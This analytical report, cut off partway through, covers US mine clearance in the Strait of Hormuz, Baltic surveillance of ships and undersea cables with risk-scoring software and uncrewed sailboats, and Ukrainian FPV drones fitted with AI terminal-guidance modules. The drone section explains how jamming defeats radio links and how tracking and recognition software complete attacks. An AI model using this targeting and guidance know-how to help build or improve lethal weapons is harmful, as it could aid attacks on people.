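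Inspecting the contacts could easily take longer than finding them. If the search found five mine-like contacts per square kilometre, there would be 1,850 to inspect. At half an hour each, one team would need 925 hours, or about 231 nights at four hours a night. With one contact per square kilometre, the team would need about 46 nights. Four vehicles and four teams could make both passes and inspect all 1,850 contacts in about 74 nights, if they finished the search before starting the inspections.

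Those inputs are guesses, and the result is not evidence of how many vehicles or teams the Navy used. But the comparison shows that better recognition software could help most by rejecting more rocks without also rejecting mines. That could save more time than a faster vehicle, and would mean fewer dives towards objects that might explode.

### The British equipment that waited

Britain also sent uncrewed mine-hunting equipment to the Middle East aboard RFA *Lyme Bay*, a Royal Fleet Auxiliary support ship that can serve as a base for drones and divers. *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) describes autonomous mine-hunting systems and a newer, remotely controlled portable underwater vehicle called the Defender. The Defender can locate and identify a mine, then attach an explosive charge that the team detonates from a safe distance.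 Ukrainian forces have already used the system, and Royal Navy officials consider it particularly effective against buoyant mines just below the surface.

The Defender does the job that American divers did by hand. Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands one of the British diving squadrons, said that using "remote means whenever possible" is a fundamental principle of bomb disposal. Remote operation keeps the diver out of danger, but a person still controls the vehicle.

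*Lyme Bay* was meant to support a coalition led by Britain and France. The two governments began assembling the coalition at a summit in Paris on 17 April, on the condition that it would deploy only once there was peace. By June, planners expected up to 15 countries to take part. Iran had reportedly shown interest in joining the clearance, but British and French officials wanted the coalition to run it and doubted Iran's ability to clear mines.

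The British force arrived in the region in late June (Schuler, 2026, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*). Conditions looked promising a week after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad, and in July Oman agreed to work with the two countries to keep its waters safe. But new attacks on ships set the plan back, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026). The United States ended the ceasefire on 8 July.

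The mission had still not started in late October. Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* reports that *Lyme Bay* was in the Middle East at that point with more than 270 sailors, over 100 of them mine-warfare specialists. France had sent two minehunters, and a French rear admiral said on 6 October that its ships and autonomous systems were "ready to go now". Meanwhile, HMS *Dragon*, the destroyer Britain had sent towards the proposed mission, went home (Forces News, *HMS Dragon back home after seven months protecting Cyprus*).

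There is no public report that anyone used *Lyme Bay*'s equipment in the strait. Hilotin cites an answer in the British Parliament that an autonomous mine-hunting capability was already working "in the region", but that could mean waters outside Hormuz. The Royal Navy had withdrawn its last Sandown-class minehunters from the Gulf and was relying on these uncrewed systems instead. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, called the replacement experimental, according to Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters*. The deployment has provided no evidence against that description, since the equipment seems never to have been used on Iran's mines.

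### Are the lanes clear?

Trump said all mines were gone from the strait's international waters, while Cooper spoke only of the established lanes. Shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times they were confident about the southern section near Oman, where US forces had been directing ships, but there was less certainty about the strait as a whole. A ship that leaves the cleared routes to avoid a collision or a drone could therefore enter water that nobody has declared safe.

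The number of mines is just as uncertain. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, said in June that Iran had placed about 80 in key shipping lanes. Intertanko, a trade group for tanker owners, said around 80 still needed clearing. But the Financial Times account included only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. JMIC's June advisory gave the position of one confirmed mine, near the southern route. This may be the same mine. Analysts said satellite images provided no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims about mining the strait.

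Slayton points out that Cooper did not say how many mines US forces had removed. If Iran laid only a handful, a careful search could well have found them all. If it laid 80 and the search found 90%, eight would remain. Even with a published total of mines destroyed, outsiders could not tell whether the clearance had succeeded unless they also knew how many Iran had laid.

Outsiders could better judge the clearance from the area searched, the number of passes and the share of dummy mines that crews and software found in similar water. The Navy has a plausible reason to keep these details secret, because Iran could use them to choose mines that the search tends to miss or places where it works poorly. But the secrecy leaves shipowners relying on the Navy's word.

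Ships' safe passages provide some independent evidence. Cooper said in August that US forces had helped 1,500 vessels through the strait, and by late October CENTCOM's total was over 3,000, according to Pavithran in *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*. Roughly 1,500 therefore passed after the announcement. If none of them hit a mine, as CENTCOM maintains, a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of safe passages) puts the upper limit on the risk per passage at about 0.2%, or one in 500, with 95% confidence.

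This is encouraging for the captain of a single ship but much less so for an insurer. About 138 vessels a day used the strait in 2025. With that much traffic, a risk of one in 500 per passage would mean that a ship hit a mine roughly every four days, at least until the remaining mines had gone off. The true risk could be far lower, even zero, but 1,500 safe passages cannot establish that. The calculation also assumes that all the passages are equally informative, but ships that kept close to Oman tested only the water they crossed.

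JMIC was more cautious than either Trump or Cooper. On 25 August, the day of Trump's second announcement, it warned of a "continued risk of drifting or uncharted mines" in and near the main lanes (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Says U.S. Navy Has Cleared All Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). It said that mine danger areas were still active and that surveying continued throughout the strait, and it repeated the warning after Cooper's announcement. Cooper and JMIC could both be right, since unknown mines might remain even if US forces had removed every known one from the lanes. JMIC's caution deserves particular weight because the United States, which leads the naval partnership behind it, had a strong interest in declaring the route safe.

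Iran's statements are weaker evidence because Iran benefits when shipowners are afraid. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in August that "no one except Iran knows the locations of these mines". Iran also says a northern channel is the only permitted route, so every reported explosion farther south encourages shipowners to use it. On 31 August the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian force that laid the mines, said a supertanker had caught fire after hitting two mines. But a week later Stephen N R wrote that maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes during the conflict.

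Such claims had become daily by November, and *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that naval experts doubted them. CENTCOM had already called reports of ships hitting mines false, according to *CENTCOM Says Strait of Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Clear of Mines* (EconoTimes, 2026). CENTCOM has reasons to deny that a ship hit a mine. A burning tanker would be hard to hide in one of the world's most closely watched waterways, but the cause of the fire would be difficult to prove.

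On 5 November a tanker's master reported an explosion at the waterline while leaving the strait. JMIC (2026) listed it as an attack, and the ship continued its voyage. A drone, a projectile or a mine near the surface might produce such a report. In August an unknown projectile had hit another tanker just above the waterline and started a fire. The cause of the November explosion can't be established from either side's label without a hull inspection or weapon fragments.

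### Keeping a cleared lane clear

Iran can also lay new mines in water that the Navy has already searched. On 30 August, three days after Cooper's announcement, US forces struck rocket launchers on Iran's Larak Island that the US military said were about to fire mines into the strait. Rockets can lay mines even if the minelaying boats are destroyed, so Cooper's assurance could have been out of date within days.

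JMIC's advice reflects this concern. In August it warned of drifting and uncharted mines, but by 24 September JMIC (2026) was telling mariners to stay alert for "attempted mining activity" in and beside the main lanes. The change suggests that new mines had become the greater worry, though JMIC did not say the old ones were gone. The advice was much the same on 12 November, when JMIC (2026) still rated the threat in the strait as severe and counted about 34 US-assisted passages a day. Tracking data showed only a few other ships, so traffic remained far below the 2025 average of 138 a day.

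Mines alone cannot explain that shortfall. JMIC attributed the severe rating to continued Iranian attacks, and recorded four more attacks on tankers in the strait and the Gulf in the same advisory. By September, war-risk insurance cost up to ten times its prewar price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. Even if every mine were found, shipowners would still face missiles, drones and the American blockade of Iranian ports.

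The dispute continued in late November. On 24 November, Iranian state television claimed that a cargo vessel had hit a mine while using an unauthorised route (Press TV, *IRGC Navy renews warning as cargo vessel strikes mine*, 2026). The next day the Guards said that two oil tankers had struck mines, exploded and caught fire, according to Oman Observer's *Iran says ships hit mines in Hormuz, warns vessels to coordinate passage* (2026). Tehran had told Washington that normal shipping would not resume until the United States met its demands, including an end to the blockade, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines* reports. In August, Iran and Oman had discussed clearing mines jointly, which could give shipowners an assurance from the side that laid them.

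Until there is a settlement, the Navy has to keep checking the lanes. Analysts can compare new sonar images with those from earlier surveys and send teams only to objects that have appeared since. That could remove most of the 1,850 inspections in the example above, but the Navy would still have to repeat the 128 hours of scanning whenever it had reason to think Iran had laid more mines.

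## Watching ships and undersea cables in the Baltic Sea

Cables on the Baltic seabed carry electricity and internet traffic between the surrounding countries, and a ship can break one by dragging its anchor. At least 11 undersea cables ruptured between late 2023 and June 2025, according to Newsday (2025). *Denmark to field unmanned vessels for monitoring busy shipping routes* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) cites an estimate that about 2,000 ships are at sea in the Baltic at any given time. Unlike a mine in a shipping lane, nearly every ship that passes over a cable is there for an innocent reason, so most of the surveillance work is deciding which few ships deserve attention.

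Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Newsday that it is "simply too expensive" to have a warship trail every Russian ship. Northern European countries have tried two cheaper tools for monitoring ships. Nordic Warden is British-led software that combines data on ships over a wide area and scores the risk each one poses to cables and pipelines. The Saildrone Voyager is an uncrewed surface vessel that collects data on the ships around it.

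### What a ship's signals reveal

Most tracking starts with AIS, the radio signal ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course. International rules require it on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 300 gross tons that sail abroad. A ship under way transmits every few seconds, and receivers on the coast and on satellites pick up the messages. Software combines these messages into a track and compares it with charted cable positions.

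A gap in the track may mean that the crew switched off the transmitter to hide something, but a broken transmitter, a crowded radio channel or a failed receiver ashore would leave the same gap. The length of the gap limits how far the ship could have gone. At 12 knots, a ship covers 44 km in two hours. If it reappears only 15 km from where it vanished, it must have slowed down, stopped or taken a detour, and an analyst would want to know whether a cable lies nearby.

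AIS positions can also be false, because receivers have no built-in way to verify what a ship broadcasts. One simple check is to calculate the ship's speed from successive reports. Two positions 60 km apart, sent ten minutes apart, would require a speed of 360 km/h, so at least one is wrong. The crew may not be to blame, since AIS relies on GPS for the ship's position and GPS interference is common in the Baltic. If the reported positions of many ships in one area jump at the same moment, interference is much more likely to be the cause.

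Speed and course can be more telling. A dragging anchor slows a ship, so a sudden loss of speed before a cable is a useful warning, and a ship that loops over the same spot may be doing something suspicious. But ships also slow down because of engine trouble or headwinds, or while they wait for a pilot. Trawlers loop over fishing grounds, and cable repair ships spend days moving slowly along cables.

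Russia's "shadow fleet" consists of hundreds of often poorly maintained ships that help it get around sanctions. Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet*, cites an estimate of 591 tankers. To identify these ships, analysts also check ownership records and other parts of a ship's history, looking for frequent changes of name, flag and owner, and for doubtful insurance. These signs are weak evidence by themselves, because ships change hands for ordinary commercial reasons and many respectable owners hold each ship through a separate company to limit their liability.

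Radar satellites can find ships that do not transmit. The satellite sends pulses towards the sea at an angle. Smooth water reflects most of the energy away, while a steel hull returns much of it, so the ship appears as a bright spot, even at night or through cloud. Software then uses AIS tracks to estimate where each transmitting ship was when the satellite took the image, and matches those positions to the spots. Analysts call ships with no matching track "dark".

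The pairing is imperfect, partly because a ship's own movement shifts its spot in the image. The shift is roughly:

distance to the satellite × ship's speed towards or away from it ÷ satellite's speed

A ship moving towards a satellite at 5 metres per second appears about 530 metres out of place in the image if the satellite is 800 km away and travelling at 7,500 metres per second. In a busy lane, that error could cause the ship to be matched with its neighbour's track. A spot with no matching AIS track may also be a fishing boat too small to need AIS, a warship, which is exempt, or a wind turbine. Each image captures only a moment, so a dark ship can cross a cable between two satellite passes without appearing in either image.

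### How a risk score rises

The British government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, from January 2025, gives the main official description of Nordic Warden. The software uses AI to assess AIS and other data, and calculates the risk posed by each vessel entering an area of interest. Operators have also registered known shadow-fleet ships in it to watch them closely. The government does not name the other data or say how the software calculates risk, so it is unclear, for example, whether Nordic Warden uses satellite images.

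A standard way of combining such signals is to multiply odds. Each signal has a factor, which is how many times as often it occurs with ships that go on to damage a cable as with other ships:

new odds = old odds × factor

If 500 ships a day entered the watched areas, and 10 of the 300,000 passages over 20 months damaged a cable, a passage chosen at random would have a 1 in 30,000 chance of being one of the ten. The table applies four signals to an imaginary tanker, and all the factors are invented.

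| What the analysts learn | Factor | Chance that this passage damages a cable | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tanker enters the area | – | 0.003% | It is on a normal trade route |
| It is on the list of shadow-fleet ships | 5 | 0.02% | Nearly all ships on the list pass without damaging anything |
| It slows from 12 to 7 knots before the cable | 20 | 0.3% | Engine trouble or a strong headwind |
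| Its AIS signal stops for two hours | 4 | 1.3% | A faulty transmitter or poor reception |
| A radar image shows a ship of its length above the cable | 3 | 3.8% | The cable runs under the shipping lane |

The tanker's odds of doing harm have risen 1,200-fold, but the probability is still only 4%. Even that is probably too high, because the method treats the signals as independent. An old, badly maintained ship is more likely to be on the list, lose engine power and have a faulty transmitter, so the table partly counts the same fact three times.

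A score like this is still useful to a watch officer who can call only a few ships a day, because calling ships with a 1 in 26 chance of causing damage is far better than calling ships at random. The score is much weaker grounds for sending a warship, let alone for accusing the crew.

Because cable damage is rare, false alarms are also a serious burden. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of harmless passages, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms over the 20 months, or five a day, compared with at most ten real ones. That would be manageable if each alarm required a short radio call, but not if each required launching an aircraft.

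### From a warning to a ship on the scene

The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a British-led partnership of ten northern European countries, runs its operations from Northwood, near London. In January 2025 its staff were monitoring 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea, the Kattegat and the Baltic. According to *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, if the system, Nordic Warden, flags a ship as a potential risk, it tracks the ship in real time and "immediately" warns the member countries and NATO.

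That wording suggests that a warning may go out before anyone checks it. Ruitenberg instead describes the force as monitoring the ship and sending the warnings, which would allow an analyst to check them first. Personnel from all ten countries work at Northwood and could review alerts, but neither account describes what they check or how often they reject an alert.

Each country then decides whether to send its own ships or aircraft. During the first trial, in June 2024, these stayed under national command while Northwood coordinated them, as the Joint Expeditionary Force's *JEF Response Option NORDIC WARDEN* (2024) explains. If there were a warning about a ship near an Estonian cable, Denmark would therefore have to agree before a Danish frigate went there, and Estonia or Finland might well have a ship or aircraft closer.

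There may be little time to arrange this. A ship travelling at 12 knots will reach a cable 10 km away in 27 minutes. In that time, a patrol ship at 25 knots can travel 21 km and a helicopter at 250 km/h about 112 km. A radio call asking the crew to check the anchor is almost immediate and is probably the most useful response to an accident. It will do little to stop a saboteur, who can answer that the anchor is up.

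When a ship drags its anchor over a long distance, authorities have more time to respond. Finnish authorities, who seized the tanker *Eagle S* in December 2024, suspected it of dragging its anchor for nearly 100 km. At 7 knots, that would have taken more than seven hours. The Joint Expeditionary Force (2025) lists the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia and several data cables as damaged on 25 December. Prompt detection might not have saved the first cable in the ship's path, but it could have saved later ones.

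The JEF activated Nordic Warden only after the damage involving the *Eagle S*, so the software could not have flagged that ship in time. On 26 January 2025, about four weeks after the activation, another ship broke a fibre-optic cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland. Neither Britain nor the JEF has said whether the software flagged that ship, or whether the cable lay in one of the 22 areas.

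The published results are counts of activity during the 2024 trial. The ten countries used 28 ships and 6 aircraft, tracked 33 "vessels of interest" and shared 99 intelligence reports. The Joint Expeditionary Force's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024) describes the vessels of interest as ships whose behaviour, "past and present", warranted investigation. The JEF did not report how many of the 33 the software had picked out, how many turned out to be harmless, or whether any dangerous ship went unnoticed, so nobody outside the operation can calculate a detection probability or a false-alarm rate.

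Vernon Coaker, a British defence minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the JEF had handed Nordic Warden over to NATO's Baltic Sentry (Coaker (2026), in *Seas and Oceans*). NATO launched that mission in January 2025 with frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones, so warnings should now reach a command with its own forces in the area. Around four dozen US Marine reconnaissance and intelligence specialists have also joined the mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Marines join NATO mission in the Baltic Sea*. Coaker did not say when the handover took place or whether NATO still uses the same software.

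### What the Saildrone Voyager does

A vessel on the spot can fill gaps left by satellites and AIS receivers. The Voyager, made by the Californian company Saildrone, is 10 metres long and looks like a small sailing boat from a distance. It runs on wind and solar power, with a diesel generator and an electric motor in reserve. Saildrone says it travels at 5 knots and can go 100 days between service stops (Saildrone).

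Saildrone's vessels carry sensors including radar, an AIS receiver and cameras (Saildrone, 2025). According to Trajectory Magazine's *The Saildrone Voyager Can Provide Constant Protection At Sea*, onboard software marks and classifies vessels in the camera images, then combines these sightings with radar and AIS data to find ships that are not transmitting. For example, if the radar shows an object 8 km to the north-east but no AIS message comes from that position, the camera may show whether it is a tanker or a yacht.

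Doing this aboard greatly reduces the data the vessel has to send by satellite. One camera streaming at 5 megabits per second would produce 54 gigabytes of video a day. A list of 1,000 sightings, each with a position, a time and a small picture, might take 50 megabytes, about a thousandth as much. But people ashore may never see images of the ships that the software missed.

Richard Jenkins, Saildrone's founder, told Newsday that the vessels give a full picture above and below the surface out to about 30 to 50 km in the open ocean. For radar, the upper figure looks optimistic because of the curve of the Earth. Radar can detect an object at up to about 4.1 × (√h + √H) km, where h is the height of the antenna and H the height of the object, both in metres. An antenna 6 metres up could therefore detect a ship 20 metres high at up to 28 km and a boat 2 metres high at up to 16 km. An object would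 have to be over 90 metres high to be detected at 50 km. AIS signals from large ships may carry farther, unless the ships have switched them off.

Four vessels that could each watch a circle with a radius of 30 km would cover about 11,300 square kilometres, or 3% of the Baltic. That could be enough to guard a few important cable crossings, but it is far too little to replace satellites or a system like Nordic Warden.

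Underwater coverage is harder to assess. Newsday mentions sonar and acoustic monitoring, but Saildrone's own account of the Danish vessels names only radar, AIS and cameras. The difference matters because some threats stay underwater. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Russian deep-sea submersibles rehearsed disabling cables near Svalbard, in the Arctic, that spring. British, Norwegian and American forces tracked the Russian vessels and stopped the exercise, but AIS and cameras would not have detected the submersibles themselves.

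### Who steers it and who sees the data

According to NVIDIA, which makes the onboard computer module, Saildrone's pilots ashore choose the waypoints and adjust the route for wind and sea conditions. The Voyager sails between the waypoints by itself. If another ship is on a course to meet it, the collision-avoidance system stops the Voyager some distance away until the ship has passed. A mission control team monitors the vessels around the clock, and other crews can contact them on the usual VHF radio channel.

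Stopping seems sensible when the Voyager meets one ship in open water, but it is less clearly safe in a crowded strait, where the Voyager may stop in a third ship's path. The Danish armaments director, Lieutenant General Kim Jørgensen, said some Danish waters were "quite busy" and he was eager to see how the vessels would cope (AFP's *Denmark deploys marine drones in Baltic and North seas* (2025)). Saildrone's published results do not include near misses or how often a pilot had to intervene.

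Saildrone owned and operated the vessels in the Danish trial, according to Marine Technology News. Sweden made a similar arrangement in October 2026. Saildrone will run four Voyagers for 360 days each in Sweden's territorial waters and economic zone (MarineLink's *Saildrone Selected for Baltic Sea Maritime Domain Mission with Swedish Armed Forces* (2026)). The company will maintain, deploy and task them, and the data will go straight to the Swedish Armed Forces. Johan Wahren of Sweden's Defence Materiel Administration said the agency was buying "a persistent maritime surveillance service", according to Naval Today's *Sweden selects four Saildrone USVs to monitor Baltic Sea* (2026).

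Robert Kleist, Saildrone's European managing director, said the arrangement lets each country "define and operate its own mission". Presumably Sweden decides what it wants watched and the company moves the vessels to do it. The Swedish navy doesn't have to train crews or repair boats, but it depends on a foreign company to keep the service running and update the recognition software. This dependence was politically awkward for Denmark because the trial began while the Trump administration was threatening to take Greenland, a Danish territory. Jenkins declined to comment on the dispute.

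Some legal control has since moved to Denmark. The first four Voyagers joined the Danish ship register in September 2026, making Denmark their flag state, the country whose law governs a ship on the open sea (Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone USVs Receive Danish Flag Registration for European Operations* (2026)). Registration makes it clearer who is responsible if a Voyager damages another boat, but it does not give Denmark ownership of the vessels or the software aboard.

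The Voyager cannot stop or board a ship, so someone else has to act on its alerts. During a NATO trial in June 2025, the vessels sent sightings to NATO operators, who could send fast uncrewed boats to investigate (Saildrone's *Unmanned, Unmatched*). In normal service, the Danish or Swedish navy decides whether to send a patrol ship or an aircraft, pass the matter to the coast guard, or keep watching. Neither country has published a case in which it followed an alert from the first sighting to a boarding.

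### NATO's trials and what followed

NATO set up Task Force X in February 2025 to add members' uncrewed vessels to its Baltic patrols. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads its transformation command, said it would fill gaps in surveillance, particularly those left by AIS (Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *NATO trials naval drones in Baltic Sea demo*). The first trials, near Denmark from 17 to 20 February, combined crewed and uncrewed vessels in manoeuvres and live firing. They showed that the vessels could operate together, but not that they could identify a saboteur.

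The June trial tested surveillance more directly. From 16 to 27 June, Voyagers watched the Gulf of Finland and the western Baltic through gale-force winds and two-metre seas. They detected hundreds of vessels a day, including shadow-fleet ships and military vessels that were not broadcasting on AIS. Saildrone's *6 Months, 92% Uptime* adds that the company was the only participant to identify every simulated enemy target. The result is hard to judge because the company does not say how many targets there were or how many harmless ships it wrongly identified as targets.

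Denmark's own trial started the same month. It was planned for three months, but the vessels worked for six. Saildrone reports that over this period they detected more than 170,000 "unique vessels", sailed more than 20,000 nautical miles and were available 92% of the time. Maritime Danmark's *Ubemandede sejldroner har klaret sig godt* repeated these figures almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

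The 170,000 figure is hard to interpret because the world's entire merchant fleet has only about 110,000 ships. It must include many yachts and fishing boats, or repeat visits by the same vessels. Either way, it measures how much traffic the sensors recorded, but not how many suspicious ships they found or missed.

The four Voyagers together covered 20,000 nautical miles in six months, an average speed of just over 1 knot. They evidently spent most of their time holding a position or moving slowly, which suits a lookout. At 5 knots, they could not have followed even a slow merchant ship for long.

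Availability of 92% is impressive for small boats in rough weather, if the sensors also worked for that share of the time. Saildrone compares it with about 30% for crewed ships over their lifetime, but six months with newly deployed boats is a much easier test than decades of service with major refits. At 92%, Sweden would lose about 115 of its 1,440 vehicle-days. If breakdowns were independent, all four vessels would be working at once about 72% of the time, and at least three about 97%. A storm that disabled several together would leave a larger gap in coverage.

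Denmark had a financial interest in the results as well as a customer's interest. Its state export and investment fund had put money into Saildrone before the trial, and the fund's chief executive praised the vessels as costing a fraction of a patrol ship. Still, Denmark and Sweden, which know more than outsiders about how the vessels perform, have both wanted more. In September 2026 a Saildrone executive told Adamowski (*With Denmark, Saildrone logs first flag registration for naval surveillance drone*, 2026) that Denmark was preparing a new contract for additional vessels. By November, Shephard's *Euronaval 2026* (2026) was referring to Denmark's "doubled deployment", which could mean a larger fleet or the extension from three months to six.

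European governments are also paying for a much larger vessel, the 45-metre *Euroguard*, which was launched in Estonia in November 2026. It can sail with or without a crew, and its planned equipment includes autonomous navigation and threat detection. The European Commission is contributing €65 million of the €95 million budget. The ship is a prototype that the builders still have to equip and test at sea, with completion due in 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Europe Launches Prototype Vessel for Protecting Undersea Cables* (2026).

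The ten JEF countries signed an agreement on closer naval cooperation in November 2026. It covers joint planning, uncrewed systems and protection against hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war (Nordic Defence Sector, *JEF countries sign agreement on deepened naval cooperation*, 2026). The countries aim to act together early in a crisis and pass to NATO command if necessary. That could shorten the time between a warning and a response, which better sensors alone cannot do.

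### After a cable breaks

Tracking data can show that a ship was crossing a cable when the cable failed. Marks on the seabed and a damaged anchor can confirm that the anchor caused the failure, but they don't prove that the crew lowered it on purpose.

Swedish authorities seized the cargo ship *Vezhen* after a cable broke near Gotland in January 2025. About a week later, they concluded that the ship had broken the cable, but that it was not sabotage. The prosecutor blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. A warning could still have helped, since a crew that doesn't know its anchor is dragging has good reason to raise it once told. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, said Nordic Warden should protect against "extreme negligence" as well as sabotage.

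The *Vezhen* was not one of Russia's shadow tankers, and Ruitenberg reports that a Chinese-flagged vessel was suspected of damaging two cables in November 2024. A system that relied heavily on the shadow-fleet list would have given both ships too low a risk score. Their speed and movements near the cables would have been better clues.

A navy has few powers to act even on a well-founded suspicion. Within 12 nautical miles of its coast, a country can enforce much of its own law. Farther out, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves most authority over a ship to its flag state. A navy may board a foreign ship there without that state's consent if it suspects piracy, slave trading, a lack of nationality or one of a few other grounds, which do not include damaging a cable. Six countries, including Britain, Denmark and Finland, agreed in December 2024 to ask suspected shadow-fleet ships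 for proof of insurance as they pass, but a captain outside territorial waters can often decline to answer.

Finland got around this problem with the *Eagle S* by directing the tanker into Finnish territorial waters and boarding it there. Prosecutors charged the captain and two officers, who blamed a technical fault for the anchor's fall. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court, the court of first instance, dismissed the case because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. It held that only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, or the officers' home countries could prosecute them. More precise tracking would not have changed the ruling, which depended on where the cables lay.

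## Ukraine's short-range drones that complete the approach alone

The most common attack drone on the Ukrainian front is a small quadcopter that carries explosives. A pilot flies it by watching video from its camera, so soldiers call it an FPV ("first-person view") drone. The drone depends on a radio link that often fails close to the target. Ukrainian companies therefore sell terminal guidance modules, small add-on computers that fly the drone for the last few hundred metres.

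The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, even doubling the share that hit their targets would matter more than most new weapons. Estimates of the gain from guidance range from less than twofold to sevenfold, and many pilots have been unimpressed.

### Why the link fails near the target

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that drones use. Both armies place portable jammers beside valuable equipment, and these have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. As a drone approaches, the pilot's signal weakens and the noise gets stronger, quadrupling each time the distance to the jammer halves. Hills or houses can also block the pilot's signal when the drone dives at its target, even if it had a clear line to the pilot from higher up. Ukrainian units also accidentally jam their own side's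 drones.

Moving targets are hardest to hit in the same part of the flight. Operators told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. A drone flying at 100 km/h closes on that truck at 40 km/h from behind and at 160 km/h head-on, so a head-on attack leaves a quarter of the time for corrections.

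### An attack from search to impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one attack near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses, and jammers had stopped two ordinary drones sent to attack it. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch, and the drone descended by itself. It lost its link to the crew on the way down but kept flying and exploded against an outside wall. The crew could not tell whether it had harmed anyone.

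In this attack, people searched for the target, identified it and decided to strike, while the software handled the steering. Most of the systems in use divide the work the same way, but they are modules that manufacturers add to existing drones. Drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was among the most widely used. Another is the TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

In a demonstration for CSIS of The Fourth Law's module, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the image and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One program then tracked the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone. A neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline, because the truck grows and turns in the image as the drone approaches and soon looks quite different from what the pilot selected.

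The advertised range of these modules has grown. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), The Fourth Law said its system handles the last 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) reported a range of up to 1,000 metres for the Kolibri, a drone with the same module, against vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. The range of a rival module, NORDA Dynamics' Underdog, rose from 400 metres to 2,000 by summer 2025. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of that year, enough for about a week of Ukraine's drone use.

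### Following an object or recognising one

The term "AI targeting" covers two different abilities, tracking and recognition. Tracking software only has to find the same patch of the image again in the next frame. It doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because the pilot has already done that. Recognition software is trained on labelled pictures to identify objects such as tanks and trucks, and it can mark them before the pilot has chosen a target.

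The TFL-1 may do both. RBC-Ukraine lists three modes for it: manual tracking, AI targeting, and a mode with a stronger neural network for armoured vehicles. The ZIR module that CSIS describes can mark infantry, artillery and tanks from 1 km away. It also recognises civilian cars and minivans, which could help a pilot avoid or attack them.

Drones widely use machine vision to lock on to and follow a target that an operator has already picked. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published that August, this was the two armies' only large-scale use of machine vision until then. Software that recognises objects is also spreading as an aid to the pilot. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that over 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use for strikes, some of which recognise equipment and people, and says that a human operator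 makes the final decision on each target.

In Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report, a pilot describes software that detects a target a kilometre away and puts a square around it, when the pilot may not have seen it at all. This is less dramatic than the headline, which translates roughly as "Found it, hit it. No operator any more." Detecting targets this way is a real advantage, and it changes what the pilot contributes. Pilots who accept a square may check little else, whereas they would at least have looked at a truck and its surroundings if they had found it themselves.

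It is hard to say how many drones now have either ability. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 were a tiny share of its fleet. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that in September of that year Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, expected most front-line drones to have such systems within six to nine months. But in December The New York Times reported that drones under full human control were still "far more abundant". The ministry's target is now 100%, but it gives no figure for the present share.

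InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, reports a Ukrainian claim that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026. The claim comes without a starting number or a definition of an AI strike, so it supports little beyond the view that use is growing fast.

### How many drones one hit takes

If each drone has the same chance p of hitting and the attempts are independent, one hit takes 1/p drones on average. At 10% that is ten drones, and at 50% it is two.

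The best-known estimate, published by CSIS in March 2025, is that the success rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80%, based on interviews rather than counts of launches and hits. Kirichenko (2025), an article published by the US Army War College, gives a rise in accuracy from 30–50% to about 80%. The Nemesis brigade bought 100 TFL-1 modules and reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

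| Origin of the figures | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Drones per hit without | Drones per hit with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5–10 | 1.3–1.4 |
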